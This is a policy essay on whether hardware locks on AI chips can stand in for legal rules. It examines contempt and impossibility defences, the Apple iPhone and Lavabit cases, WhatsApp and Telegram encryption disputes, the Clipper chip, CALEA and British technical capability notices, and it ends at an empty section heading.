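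Hardware also can't compensate the people it harms. If a false alarm stopped a hospital's AI system for a week, the hospital would need a legal claim against the chipmaker, the auditor or the government. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause when they fail to take "reasonable care", even if they obey AI legislation. Under that rule, a company that waited the full 60 days enforced by the chip but ran poor safety tests could still lose in court if the model it released caused serious damage.

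People can also amend a law that turns out badly. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exception that let people unlock newly bought mobile phones to use on another network. More than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exception. The agency in Amodei's proposal could similarly lengthen the wait if 60 days proved too short. A chip with updatable rules could follow the change, but only if whoever held the update keys agreed.

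### The case against discretion

People who favour hardware have a serious reply, which is that discretion is the weakness they want to remove. An official with the power to grant exceptions can grant one to a friend. Powerful companies can hire better lawyers to argue over what "reasonable" means and can delay a penalty for years. A government that sees "significantly greater capabilities" in the treaty will suspect its rival of interpreting the phrase in its own favour.

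Standards can also be unfair to the people who have to follow them. From 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, and drivers only had to be "reasonable and prudent". A police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles an hour on a clear, dry road but would not say what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck down the standard as too vague, and the legislature then set a limit of 75. The judges preferred a rule because drivers could know in advance whether they were breaking it.

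The parties to an AI agreement could follow Montana and promise only what a machine can check. The third premise would then be true because they had written the promise to match the chip. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag under which companies may use only models above a certain age for AI research. Unlike a rule about "significantly greater" capabilities, this doesn't require measuring how good a model is. annawang quotes a nine-month version from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Filing a model's hash with an auditor shows that the weights existed by that date, so a chip could enforce the lag by running only models whose hashes were filed at least nine months ago.

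The chip would still have to distinguish AI research from other work. The parties could avoid this problem by applying the lag to all uses, inside and outside the company, which elifland and romeo call a "uniform" lag. That would make the rule simpler for the chip to enforce, but it would also block more harmless activity. A hospital, for example, would have to wait nine months to use a better diagnostic model.

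People would also still use discretion in choosing nine months instead of six, and in deciding to change the limit later. That may still be an improvement, because the parties can argue about one number in public before anyone has broken the rule. Two rival governments with no court that both trust might therefore accept a crude limit, because they prefer its known errors to the other side's judgement. A company and its regulator in the same country have less reason to accept those errors, since they already have a court that can hear unusual cases.

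## When a court is told that compliance is impossible

The fourth premise of the substitution argument is that courts accept technical impossibility as final. No court is known to have considered such a claim about an AI chip, but judges have heard similar claims from Apple, an email provider, two messaging services, and people who had deliberately put their money out of their own reach.

### Inability as a defence

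A court can hold someone in contempt for disobeying its order. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt is meant to make the person obey, usually through a daily fine or a jail term that ends when they comply. Civil contempt therefore serves no purpose against someone who can't comply.

American courts accept impossibility as a defense to civil contempt, but they require evidence. The leading case is *United States v. Rylander* (1983), in which the tax authorities had demanded the records of two companies from their president, Rylander. He dodged court officers for months and did not appeal when a judge ordered him to produce the records. At his contempt hearing he swore that he did not have them, then refused to answer questions about this because the answers might incriminate him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding. It agreed that a court has no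 reason to continue with civil contempt when compliance is impossible, but held that the person claiming impossibility must produce evidence, and that the trial judge could disregard Rylander's sworn statement because he had refused to be cross-examined on it.

Before the judge ordered Rylander to produce the records, he could have argued that he did not have them. After missing that chance, he could argue only that he was unable to comply at the time of the contempt hearing. A company that relies on a hardware lock should therefore explain the lock before the judge issues an order.

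Similar rules apply to criminal contempt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, a good-faith inability to comply is a complete defence, but the defendant has to demonstrate it.

A technology company would probably need its engineers to testify about the design and answer hostile questions. Remote attestation could help by showing that a chip was running firmware with no override, but it could not show that the chipmaker was unable to sign different firmware the next day.

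### A lock installed before the order

Courts disagree about whether inability to comply excuses people who caused it themselves. In his dissent in Rylander's case, Justice Thurgood Marshall read an earlier decision, *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), as protecting anyone who is now unable to comply, even if they had wrongly failed to act when they could. Other judges have been less forgiving, especially in cases about offshore trusts.

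In 1991 Stephan Lawrence moved about $7 million into an offshore trust. Two months later, arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million to the investment bank Bear Stearns. He later went bankrupt, and a judge ordered him to turn over the trust's money. Lawrence said he had no power to do so, but the judge did not believe him and sent him to jail. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the decision and added that impossibility is no defence for a person who is responsible for it. Lawrence spent about six years in jail before a judge concluded that keeping him there would not make him pay.

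The trust in *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999) was even more like a hardware lock. In 1995 a couple named Anderson set up a trust in the Cook Islands, with a clause that removed them as trustees if a court put them under pressure. Three years later, the US government sued them over an alleged telemarketing fraud, and a judge ordered them to return the trust's money to the United States. The foreign trustee removed them, as the clause provided, and refused to send the money. The judge jailed the Andersons anyway. The appeals court upheld the decision, partly because the Andersons still had other powers over the trust. It also said it doubted that anyone would send millions of dollars abroad and keep no control.

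The Andersons set up their trust years before the order, so an early date alone does not make an inability to comply innocent. The purpose of the arrangement also matters, as does any control its maker has kept. A phone company that encrypts every customer's data to protect it from thieves has a much better explanation than a debtor with a trust in the Cook Islands. The company also owed nobody access to the data when it designed the phone.

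AI governance hardware is harder to classify. Two labs that lock their chips to limit training have a respectable purpose, but they also want to be unable to reverse the decision later, and a court order is one thing that might otherwise make them reverse it. No court has decided such a case, but a judge would probably accept a lock that a lab had installed to reassure a rival, before anyone had a legal claim against the lab. If the lab had installed it after learning that novelists were about to sue, a judge would probably treat the lab's inability to comply as self-inflicted.

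### What a court can ask of a bystander

Lawrence and the Andersons were parties to their cases, but a court may also want help from a company that has done nothing wrong. US federal courts can use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets them issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work, provided the orders are consistent with established legal principles.

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). A judge had authorised FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The phone company told the agents which wires to use but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the recording devices out of sight, suggesting that they string their own cables instead. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere to do this without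 alerting the suspects.

The justices voted five to four to uphold the order to help. They held that the Act covers bystanders who could frustrate a court's order, but that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on them. The suspects were using the company's own lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The work took little effort, and the FBI would pay for it. The company itself used the same type of device to check bills and detect fraud. The FBI could not have carried out the surveillance without the company.

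Later courts have turned these points into a three-part test that considers how close the company is to the matter, how heavy the burden would be and whether the company's help is necessary. Under this test the government also has to claim impossibility, by arguing that it can't do the job alone.

Judges have since applied the precedent to phones. According to Techdirt's *DOJ Using Antiquated 1789 'All Writs Act'* (2014), a New York judge relied on it to order a manufacturer to try to unlock a phone, but first gave the company a chance to object that the work would be too burdensome.

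### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016, Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search Farook's phone (*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*). Apple had to disable the erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware required. It could do this with special software that would run only on that phone, and it had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

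Apple could not look up the passcode, but it could remove the obstacles to guessing it. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. According to Apple's published figure, the hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to test each guess, so a computer could have tried them all in less than 14 minutes.

The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI needed Apple's signing key or Apple's help, just as an AI chip's owner needs the chipmaker to install new rules. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors pointed out that Apple had conceded it could do the work and had estimated that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. They also noted that Apple had once said it was "not technically feasible" to extract data from phones running its newer software, but later said that it "will not" do so.

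To answer the objection that writing software is a much greater imposition than leasing a telephone line, prosecutors cited a 1980 appeals court decision upholding an order that required a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. However, that court had cautioned against using its decision to impose duties on private companies wholesale. The phone company was also programming its own equipment for a fairly ordinary task, whereas Apple would have been removing security features that it had built and advertised. Apple's manager of user privacy called the proposed software "GovtOS", according to MPR News' *Apple court filing calls iPhone order dangerous, unconstitutional* (2016).

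In its reply, Apple (2016) argued that the All Writs Act fills small gaps in court procedure and is no "magic wand" for obtaining powers that Congress has declined to grant. It also asked the judge to consider the danger to millions of other people if the government could demand such software. Apple did not rely on a claim that compliance was impossible. Prosecutors answered that the software would work on one phone and would never have to leave Apple's premises.

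The judge never ruled on these arguments. On 10 March, prosecutors wrote that only Apple could remove the barriers. On 21 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, they asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. By 28 March the FBI had the data, and the judge cancelled her order the next day. The government had said since its first request on 16 February that it could not search the phone without Apple's help, and that claim lasted just under six weeks.

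### The Brooklyn iPhone

A judge did rule on a similar request in a New York drug case. Agents had seized an iPhone from Jun Feng, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell drugs. The phone ran older software that Apple could bypass without writing new code, and Apple had helped the government unlock phones at least 70 times before. Apple first said it would unlock Feng's phone if a court lawfully ordered it to, and helped draft the order. But when the judge invited Apple to comment on whether the All Writs Act allowed such an order, it objected.

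Judge James Orenstein refused the government's request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (2016). He concluded that Congress had considered giving the government this power and chosen not to, so a court could not grant it through the All Writs Act.

He added that he would have refused even if the Act applied. Feng had used his own phone, whereas the gamblers in the 1977 case had used the phone company's lines. Apple was not a public utility, and unlocking customers' phones was not part of its normal business. Orenstein also doubted that the government needed Apple's help, because prosecutors in another case had said government technicians had a tool for getting past iPhone passcodes.

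The government argued that Apple's software was "thwarting" the search warrant. Orenstein replied that Apple was "merely declining to offer assistance". He worried that the government's theory had no clear limit. He asked whether a court could force a drug company that opposed the death penalty to supply drugs for executions, and the government did not answer directly.

This reasoning would help a chipmaker whose customer had committed a crime. But the decision came from a magistrate judge and does not bind other courts. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the case in April 2016 after someone gave them the passcode. Neither iPhone case therefore produced a higher court's decision on whether the Act can force a company to defeat its own lock.

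### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small company that sold encrypted email. In June 2013 a court authorised the FBI to collect information about one customer's messages, such as when he sent them and to whom, but not their contents. According to *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, told agents that he could not provide the information because the customer had turned on encryption. But he also led them to believe that he had the technical ability to decrypt it, and said that Lavabit did not want to "defeat [its] own system".

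Levison let the FBI install a monitoring device, but without Lavabit's private keys the device recorded mostly unreadable data. The company had only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 users, so handing over one key could expose every user. Levison offered to collect the customer's data himself for $2,000, plus $1,500 for daily updates. The government refused because it wanted the data immediately and could not check whether his copy was accurate.

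A judge ordered Levison to surrender the keys by 2 August. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until Levison provided the keys in a usable form. He did so two days later, and closed the company.

Lavabit lost its appeal, but largely for procedural reasons. Homan and Kincaid (2013), in *United States v. Lavabit*, explain that the company had objected to turning over the keys in only one sentence, which did not preserve its challenge for the appeal. According to Just Security, the appeals court did not decide whether the surveillance law covers encryption keys. The case is therefore weak authority on what a court may demand, but stronger evidence of what a court can achieve in practice, since a company that had the keys gave them up after two days of fines.

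### Brazil's suspensions of WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient have the keys, and the company said it could not give Brazilian police messages it was unable to read. Between December 2015 and July 2016, judges in three states responded by ordering phone companies to block WhatsApp throughout Brazil. Higher courts lifted each block within about a day. In March 2016, police also arrested an executive of Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, and released him the next day.

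The judge who ordered the July block had anticipated WhatsApp's defence. If the company could not decrypt old messages, she wanted it to divert new ones before encryption. WhatsApp would have had to change its product to do this. The president of Brazil's Supreme Court lifted her block the same day because cutting off a service that so many people relied on appeared disproportionate.

Two constitutional challenges were already before the Supreme Court. In May 2020 Justices Rosa Weber and Edson Fachin voted against interpreting Brazil's internet law to allow orders that would weaken end-to-end encryption. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, which suspended the judgment. Two votes on a court of eleven did not settle the question, and one of the cases was still pending when the court listed it for judgment again in November 2024.

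### Telegram and the European Court of Human Rights

Telegram gave Russia's security service, the FSB, a similar answer. In July 2017 the FSB ordered the company to provide the information needed to decrypt messages from six accounts whose users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption by default, but these users had switched it on through a feature called "secret chat". The company said it could not comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone.

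According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Moscow court fined Telegram in December 2017, and another ordered the app blocked the following April. But Telegram was still working in Russia when the European court gave its judgment. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, brought the European case, arguing that giving the FSB the keys would expose everyone's messages.

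The court found that the Russian law violated his right to privacy. The law required companies to store all users' communications, give the security services access without adequate safeguards, and decrypt messages, including those with end-to-end encryption. The court concluded that these requirements, taken together, could not be regarded as "necessary in a democratic society", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Telegram Does Not Have to Decrypt Messages for Russian Government*. EFF, a digital rights group, called the judgment a milestone because it recognised that weakening encryption can lead to indiscriminate surveillance.

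The judgment had little effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe in 2022, but it matters to the court's 46 remaining member states. The court decided that if Telegram made compliance possible, the harm to everyone else would be too great. The judgment did not establish that a company may ignore an order because compliance is technically impossible.

### What companies mean by "cannot"

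A company that says it "cannot" comply may mean very different things.

| What the company means | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It has the means but will not use them | New York Telephone | The Supreme Court upheld the order |
| | Feng's iPhone | The judge refused to order help |
| | Lavabit | The company gave up its keys after the judge imposed fines |
| It cannot comply without writing new software | Farook's iPhone | The judge ordered help, then cancelled the order when the FBI no longer needed it |
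| It cannot comply without weakening the product for everyone | WhatsApp | Judges blocked the service, and higher courts lifted the blocks |
| | Telegram | Russian courts fined and blocked it, and the European court found the law disproportionate |

None of these companies had lost all power over its system. By contrast, someone who has destroyed the only copy of a key has the strongest defence under Rylander's case if he can prove the loss and did not destroy the key to avoid an order.

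The table also shows that a company's degree of control does not predict the result very well. Apple had an easier task in Brooklyn than in San Bernardino, yet the Brooklyn judge, Orenstein, refused the order. He was more concerned with whether the court had the authority to make Apple help than with how easily Apple could do so.

### An order to disclose protected weights

No court is known to have ordered an AI developer to disclose enclave-protected weights or a chipmaker to disable a licence check, so what follows is an inference from the older cases.

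Suppose the novelists suing an AI lab want their expert to examine its model's weights for traces of their books. The model runs only inside enclaves on a host's machines, and the lab tells the judge that it cannot extract the weights. This defence would probably fail, because the lab trained the model and almost certainly either has another copy or controls the server that holds the decryption key. Its objection, like Levison's, would be that it does not want to defeat its own system.

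The lab would have less protection than Apple did because it is a party to the lawsuit. The novelists would not need the All Writs Act, since the ordinary rules on evidence require a party to produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". The lab could argue that disclosure would be excessive or expose trade secrets, and a judge might respond by letting the expert examine the weights only in a secure room.

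The host has a stronger claim that it cannot comply, because it doesn't have the key and its enclaves are designed to keep it from getting one. But its physical access to the machines might let it defeat that protection, so a judge might ask whether the host really cannot obtain the weights or could do so by attacking its own machines. Orenstein's reasoning would favour the host, because such an attack is not part of its business and the court could turn to the developer instead. If the developer were abroad and beyond the court's reach, the case for an order would be stronger, because the host's help might be the only way to get the weights.

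The lab could try to make its inability genuine by deleting every other copy of the weights and the key. If it did so once it expected a lawsuit, the judge could punish it for destroying evidence. Deleting them earlier would leave the lab unable to repair or retrain its own model, which few companies would accept.

### An order to disable a licence check

Suppose a hospital's AI chips have slowed down because a licensing company refuses to renew their permits, and a judge orders the company to get them running normally again. The outcome would depend on how the system was designed.

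If the company issues a new permit every 30 days, it can comply by signing one more, which is even more routine than leasing a telephone line. If it has to remove the check, it may need to write and sign new firmware, as Apple would have had to do in San Bernardino. The judge could narrow the order by limiting the firmware to the hospital's chips. An order to hand over the signing key itself would be much harder to justify, because anyone with the key could unlock every chip, just as one of Lavabit's keys could expose all its customers.

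Designers who give each customer a separate key limit the damage if somebody steals one, but they also weaken the company's best argument against a court order, that complying for one customer would endanger all the others.

A chip that requires signatures from several governments gives its maker a stronger claim that it cannot comply. If the chip needed three keys and an American company held one, a US judge could order the company to sign but could not compel the two foreign governments that held the others. The judge might still ask how the company came to depend on them. An agreement telling the other keyholders to refuse whenever one of them was acting under a court order would look a lot like the Andersons' trust, though the governments would be protecting a security agreement, not hiding a debtor's money. The company would probably still have to show that it had asked for the other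 signatures and had no other way to help.

### When the inability is real

A court that accepts an impossibility defence still has other remedies. In the earlier example, locked chips stop a lab from obeying an order to retrain its best model without the novelists' books. The judge might first ask whether the lab could use different chips, since a lock on one set of machines does not stop a company from renting others unless the company has also promised not to.

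If the lab really had no way to retrain the model, daily fines for failing to do so would serve no purpose. The judge could instead order the lab to stop using the model, or to pay the novelists for their losses. Similarly, under contract law, a company that makes it impossible to keep its own promise usually still has to compensate the other side.

The fourth premise is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A court that accepts an act is impossible will normally stop trying to force it, but may still order a related act, turn to someone else who can help, or make the company pay. Companies can respond by giving up more control over their products, as Apple did when it changed the iPhone's encryption, and legislatures by requiring companies to keep a means of access.

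## Key escrow and laws that require access

A judge who accepts that a company cannot comply has to work with the existing product, but a legislature or a minister can order the company to build a different one. The fifth premise of the substitution argument is that governments do not override a hardware guarantee, forbid it or punish people for using it. Encryption is a useful test of this premise because governments and technology companies have argued over it for more than thirty years.

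### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s AT&T was developing a device that encrypted telephone calls, so police with a wiretap order would have heard only noise. The US government responded with key escrow, storing a copy of a decryption key with a third party so that the state can obtain it. The Clinton administration announced a chip called Clipper in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). Government engineers had designed it for inexpensive devices that people could attach to an ordinary phone. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described the chip as tamper-proof in *The Clipper Chip* (1993).

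Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, which was split between two escrow agents. Each agent held a string of 80 random ones and zeros, and anyone who wanted the key had to combine both strings digit by digit. A thief who stole one agent's string would therefore have learned nothing about the key. If each agent had instead held half of an 80-digit key, the thief would have had to guess only the other 40 digits, which leaves about a trillion possibilities.

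Suppose police were tapping a drug smuggler's Clipper phone. Along with the encrypted call, the chip would send its serial number and a scrambled copy of the key for that call. The police would show their court order to both escrow agents, combine the two parts of the chip's key, and use that key to unscramble the call's key so they could listen.

The administration promised that two "independent entities" would hold the keys. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named them as NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Dividing each key between them protected people from a dishonest employee at one agency, but both agencies answered to the president.

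Clipper was voluntary, so the administration tried to create a market for it. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand devices, and the White House directed her to pay for them from a Justice Department fund for forfeited assets. In February 1994 the government adopted the chip's design as a voluntary federal standard and promised to allow exports of products containing it to most countries, but kept its restrictions on exporting the most sophisticated encryption devices. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the same strong encryption product at home and abroad then had a reason to choose Clipper.

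### Why Clipper failed

The Clipper chip never caught on, and Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, blames flaws in its design. In 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that people could use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. But this doesn't explain why customers stayed away, since the flaw hindered the police and left users' calls at least as private as before. Hurwitz argues more persuasively that securing a conversation between two people is already hard, and that giving a third party access makes the system much more complicated.

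Clipper also had commercial problems. The government kept the algorithm secret, so customers had to rely on a panel of outside experts that the government had invited to examine it. Manufacturers had to buy the chip, while anyone could download encryption software such as PGP for free. The White House said that Clipper's encryption was stronger than that of many commercial products, but buyers took on the risk that the stored keys would be misused or stolen. A foreign bank had little reason to accept that risk when two US government offices held the keys. The export incentive therefore appealed more to sellers than to their customers, who could get encryption without escrow from foreign suppliers, as the Cato Institute's *Encryption and Wiretapping* (1999) pointed out.

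The political opposition began within days of the announcement, more than a year before Blaze's work appeared. Many people suspected, with some grounds, that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. According to the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), a senator had told his colleagues that the previous administration wanted "trap doors" in any encryption that the targets of its investigations might use. When the Clinton administration announced Clipper, it would not rule out legal limits on stronger encryption, and called the matter a fundamental policy question. By February 1994 it said it had no intention of restricting encryption within the United States. The Cato Institute later objected on principle that the police may intercept a message and read it if they can, but have never had the right to make people speak in a way that is easy to understand.

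Of these causes, the commercial and political ones probably mattered most, and they reinforced each other. Clipper would help the police only if nearly everyone used it, including criminals, who could buy something else. A ban on the alternatives might have solved that problem, but the administration had dropped the idea because of opposition. In January 2000 the government relaxed its export rules to let companies sell most strong encryption abroad without escrow.

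### A law that excuses companies without the key

While the administration was promoting Clipper, Congress was considering a different obstacle to wiretaps, the rapid growth of mobile phone services and the move to digital networks. The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which it or other police forces had trouble with wiretaps. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept a customer's calls. Hurwitz compares this duty to building codes, which require builders to put in exits before there is a fire.

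CALEA does not, however, require a phone company to decrypt a customer's call unless the company provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt" it. A company that sells an encrypted service and keeps the keys must therefore decrypt the call, but if the keys exist only in the customers' handsets, it can comply by handing over the encrypted signal. A House committee's report on the bill, *Rept. 103-827* (1994), confirms that a company may introduce an encryption service that it cannot decrypt.

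Congress made a similar allowance for other technical obstacles. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for breaking CALEA's design rules, but it can order compliance only if the police have no reasonable alternative and the company could reasonably comply using available technology. Otherwise the company may launch its service even if nobody can tap it. The committee noted that the original versions of the bill would have banned such services, so legislators had considered a ban before deciding to accept technical impossibility as a defense.

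Hurwitz warns against reading the encryption clause as a general endorsement of encryption. The FBI stopped pressing for a ban partly because it expected Clipper to spread and solve the problem. In the following decades, Congress passed neither the FBI's proposals to limit encryption nor rival bills to protect it. Hurwitz thinks it is a mistake to infer what Congress wants from bills it did not pass, which weakens the judge's reasoning in the Brooklyn iPhone case.

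CALEA shows that a statute can make a company's technical inability a complete defence. But the protection comes from the statute, which a later Congress could repeal. CALEA also covers only telecommunications carriers, so neither a chipmaker nor an AI developer could rely on it.

### Britain's notices to Apple

The British Parliament took nearly the opposite approach. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help when the authorities obtain a warrant. The notice can require the company to remove "electronic protection" it has applied to its customers' data. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it.

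Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Home Secretary to consider technical feasibility and cost before giving a company a notice. Under CALEA, a phone company without the key is excused from decrypting, but in Britain the missing key is only one consideration and may even be the reason for the notice. The company must comply, and it may not reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission. A 2024 amendment also lets the government require companies to tell it in advance about changes to their services that could reduce its access.

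In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice concerning iCloud, its online storage service, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can decrypt them if it receives a warrant. Customers could switch on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for most data only on their devices. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to provide this data for users anywhere in the world.

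Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users in February 2025 and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The US government also objected. On 19 August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. It applied only to "British users", but Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody outside the case knows whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

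On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", without deciding whether the January notice was lawful. *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light* (Figueiredo, 2026) concluded that other companies with encrypted services had learned little about how the government might use its powers.

Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and on 19 November the tribunal ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The judges found that officials had already authorised briefings to newspapers about it. They added that "anyone with even a passing interest" in the topic already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal has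 not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but expects to do so in the first half of 2027.

One of Apple's five grounds is that the government cannot use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. This ground comes closer than anything else in these cases to the question of whether a minister can forbid a company to offer security that the company itself cannot bypass. If Apple wins on this ground, the government might have to ask Parliament for a new power.

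### What the government got

Commentators disagree about whether Apple obeyed. Computer Weekly says Apple withdrew the feature rather than comply. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple in effect complied by withdrawing it. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". If the notice requires only that, Martin is probably right about new customers, because Apple holds the keys to their backups.

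Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in the UK but kept it everywhere else. It did not build a tool for breaking the encryption, and the government did not accept that access was impossible. The switch from a worldwide notice to a British one had little to do with engineering, since Apple's encryption worked the same way before and after. Computer Weekly reports that the change ended a growing diplomatic row with the United States.

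The government has had less success with people who were already using the feature. Apple cannot switch it off for them, because only they hold the keys. Apple has said they will have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found no sign of a deadline 21 months after Apple announced the change.

A company that cannot break a protection itself may still be able to make its customers give that protection up. A chipmaker would have similar power over AI chips it had already sold. If a government ordered it to remove a limit on training, the chipmaker could write new firmware without the limit and refuse to attest chips that still ran the old version. The owners could keep the limit, but they would lose attestation, which many of their customers rely on.

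### NVIDIA's comparison with Clipper

In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The statement calls Clipper a policy and technical failure and argues that built-in controls on AI chips would repeat it, creating single points of failure, helping hackers and damaging trust in American technology. NVIDIA compares a hardwired off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company does not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

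CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the comparison with Clipper fails for location checks because they need only a software update, they reveal nothing about what a chip is computing, and companies would run them, telling the government only about credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and supports the bill the paper is named after, which would not require kill switches.

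The point about content is the strongest. Clipper was meant to let the government listen to private conversations, whereas a location check shows that a chip is within about 50 miles of a certain place. A government that abused the check would learn roughly where a company's data centres are, which is often already public.

The point about software is weaker. Location checks need no new hardware because they rely on the keys and certificates that NVIDIA already uses for attestation. So the central keys that worried Clipper's critics are still there. The fund also quotes NVIDIA's remark that software features "controlled by the user" are not backdoors, but it omits the word "optional" from the start of the sentence. A legally required location check is not optional, even if the owner installs the software.

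Company control offers some protection, but the Apple case shows how a government can give secret orders to a company that runs a system. NVIDIA's monitoring programme also lets the US Commerce Department audit where chips are. The programme is read-only, which is consistent with NVIDIA's promise not to build kill switches. But some cloud companies now have to accept it, which is less consistent with the idea that monitoring should be optional.

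The comparison with Clipper is closer for a chip that stops without a current licence.

| | Clipper | Location check by software | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the central keys | Two US government agencies | The chipmaker | Whoever signs the licences |
| What the keyholder can do to a user | Help the police listen to calls | Help to find out roughly where a chip is | Slow or stop the chip |
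| What a thief could do with the keys | Listen to calls he had intercepted | Make another machine pose as a missing chip | Unlock chips that should be locked |
| What a buyer could choose instead | Other encryption products | Few comparable chips | Few comparable chips |

Theft of Clipper's keys would have harmed the people who used the chip, whereas theft of a licensing key would mostly help owners who wanted to escape the rule, and so harm the public. But NVIDIA's warning about hackers still applies to the servers that issue the licences. Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days and requests it only on the last day. If hackers kept the server offline for three days, about a tenth of the chips would slow down or stop, including some in hospitals. Designers can reduce this risk by having each chip request its licence ten days early. The three-day attack would then affect none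 of the chips, though one lasting more than ten days would still affect some.

### Would buyers accept it?

Clipper's buyers could easily choose another product, but AI companies have fewer alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA would therefore probably lose fewer customers over a location check than Clipper's makers lost over escrow. The CAIS Action Fund expects sales to rise. It argues that a government that can track chips has less reason to restrict exports, so American companies could sell more chips to friendly countries.

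This is similar to the Clinton administration's offer in 1994 of easier exports for products with a government key. Foreign customers had little reason to want those products because they could get encryption without escrow elsewhere. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants the best AI chips may accept ones that report their location. It might refuse if Chinese chips became nearly as good, or if the American ones came with an off-switch that Washington could use in a trade dispute. Neither NVIDIA nor the fund estimates how many buyers would leave, and neither is neutral, since NVIDIA profits from selling chips and the fund is campaigning for a bill.

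Secret orders could damage buyers' trust more than a publicly known control. If a government secretly ordered NVIDIA to approve weaker firmware, chips running it would still pass attestation, and customers would have no warning. NVIDIA says that its chips contain no backdoors, but a company under a British-style order could not legally tell its customers about it. This problem would exist even if AI chips had no governance features, because it comes from the chipmaker's power to decide which firmware counts as genuine.

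### An access order for an AI cloud

No government is known to have used a law of this kind against AI hardware. But a British cloud company might one day rent out an AI model that runs inside enclaves, and tell its customers that even its staff cannot read their prompts. If the police then got a warrant for one customer's prompts, the company could truthfully reply that it cannot provide them.

Britain has no encryption clause like CALEA's that would excuse a cloud company from decrypting prompts when it does not hold the key. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, if the company counts as a telecommunications operator, the Home Secretary could give it a notice requiring it to make sure that it can provide prompts in future. The company could comply without breaking the enclave by moving its British customers to ordinary servers, much as Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection.

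Remote attestation would still help the customers in this case. If their software checked for a genuine enclave before sending each prompt, it would refuse to send anything to the ordinary servers. The customers would then know something had changed, even if the law prevented the company from explaining why. They could take their business abroad, but could not make the company keep offering the enclave.

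Governments might resist a limit on training less than they have resisted encryption. Encryption keeps police from reading data, whereas a limit on training could help a government control companies and rival states. The government would have more reason to object if the limit also applied to its own armed forces.

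## The Anthropic and Pentagon rulings of 2026

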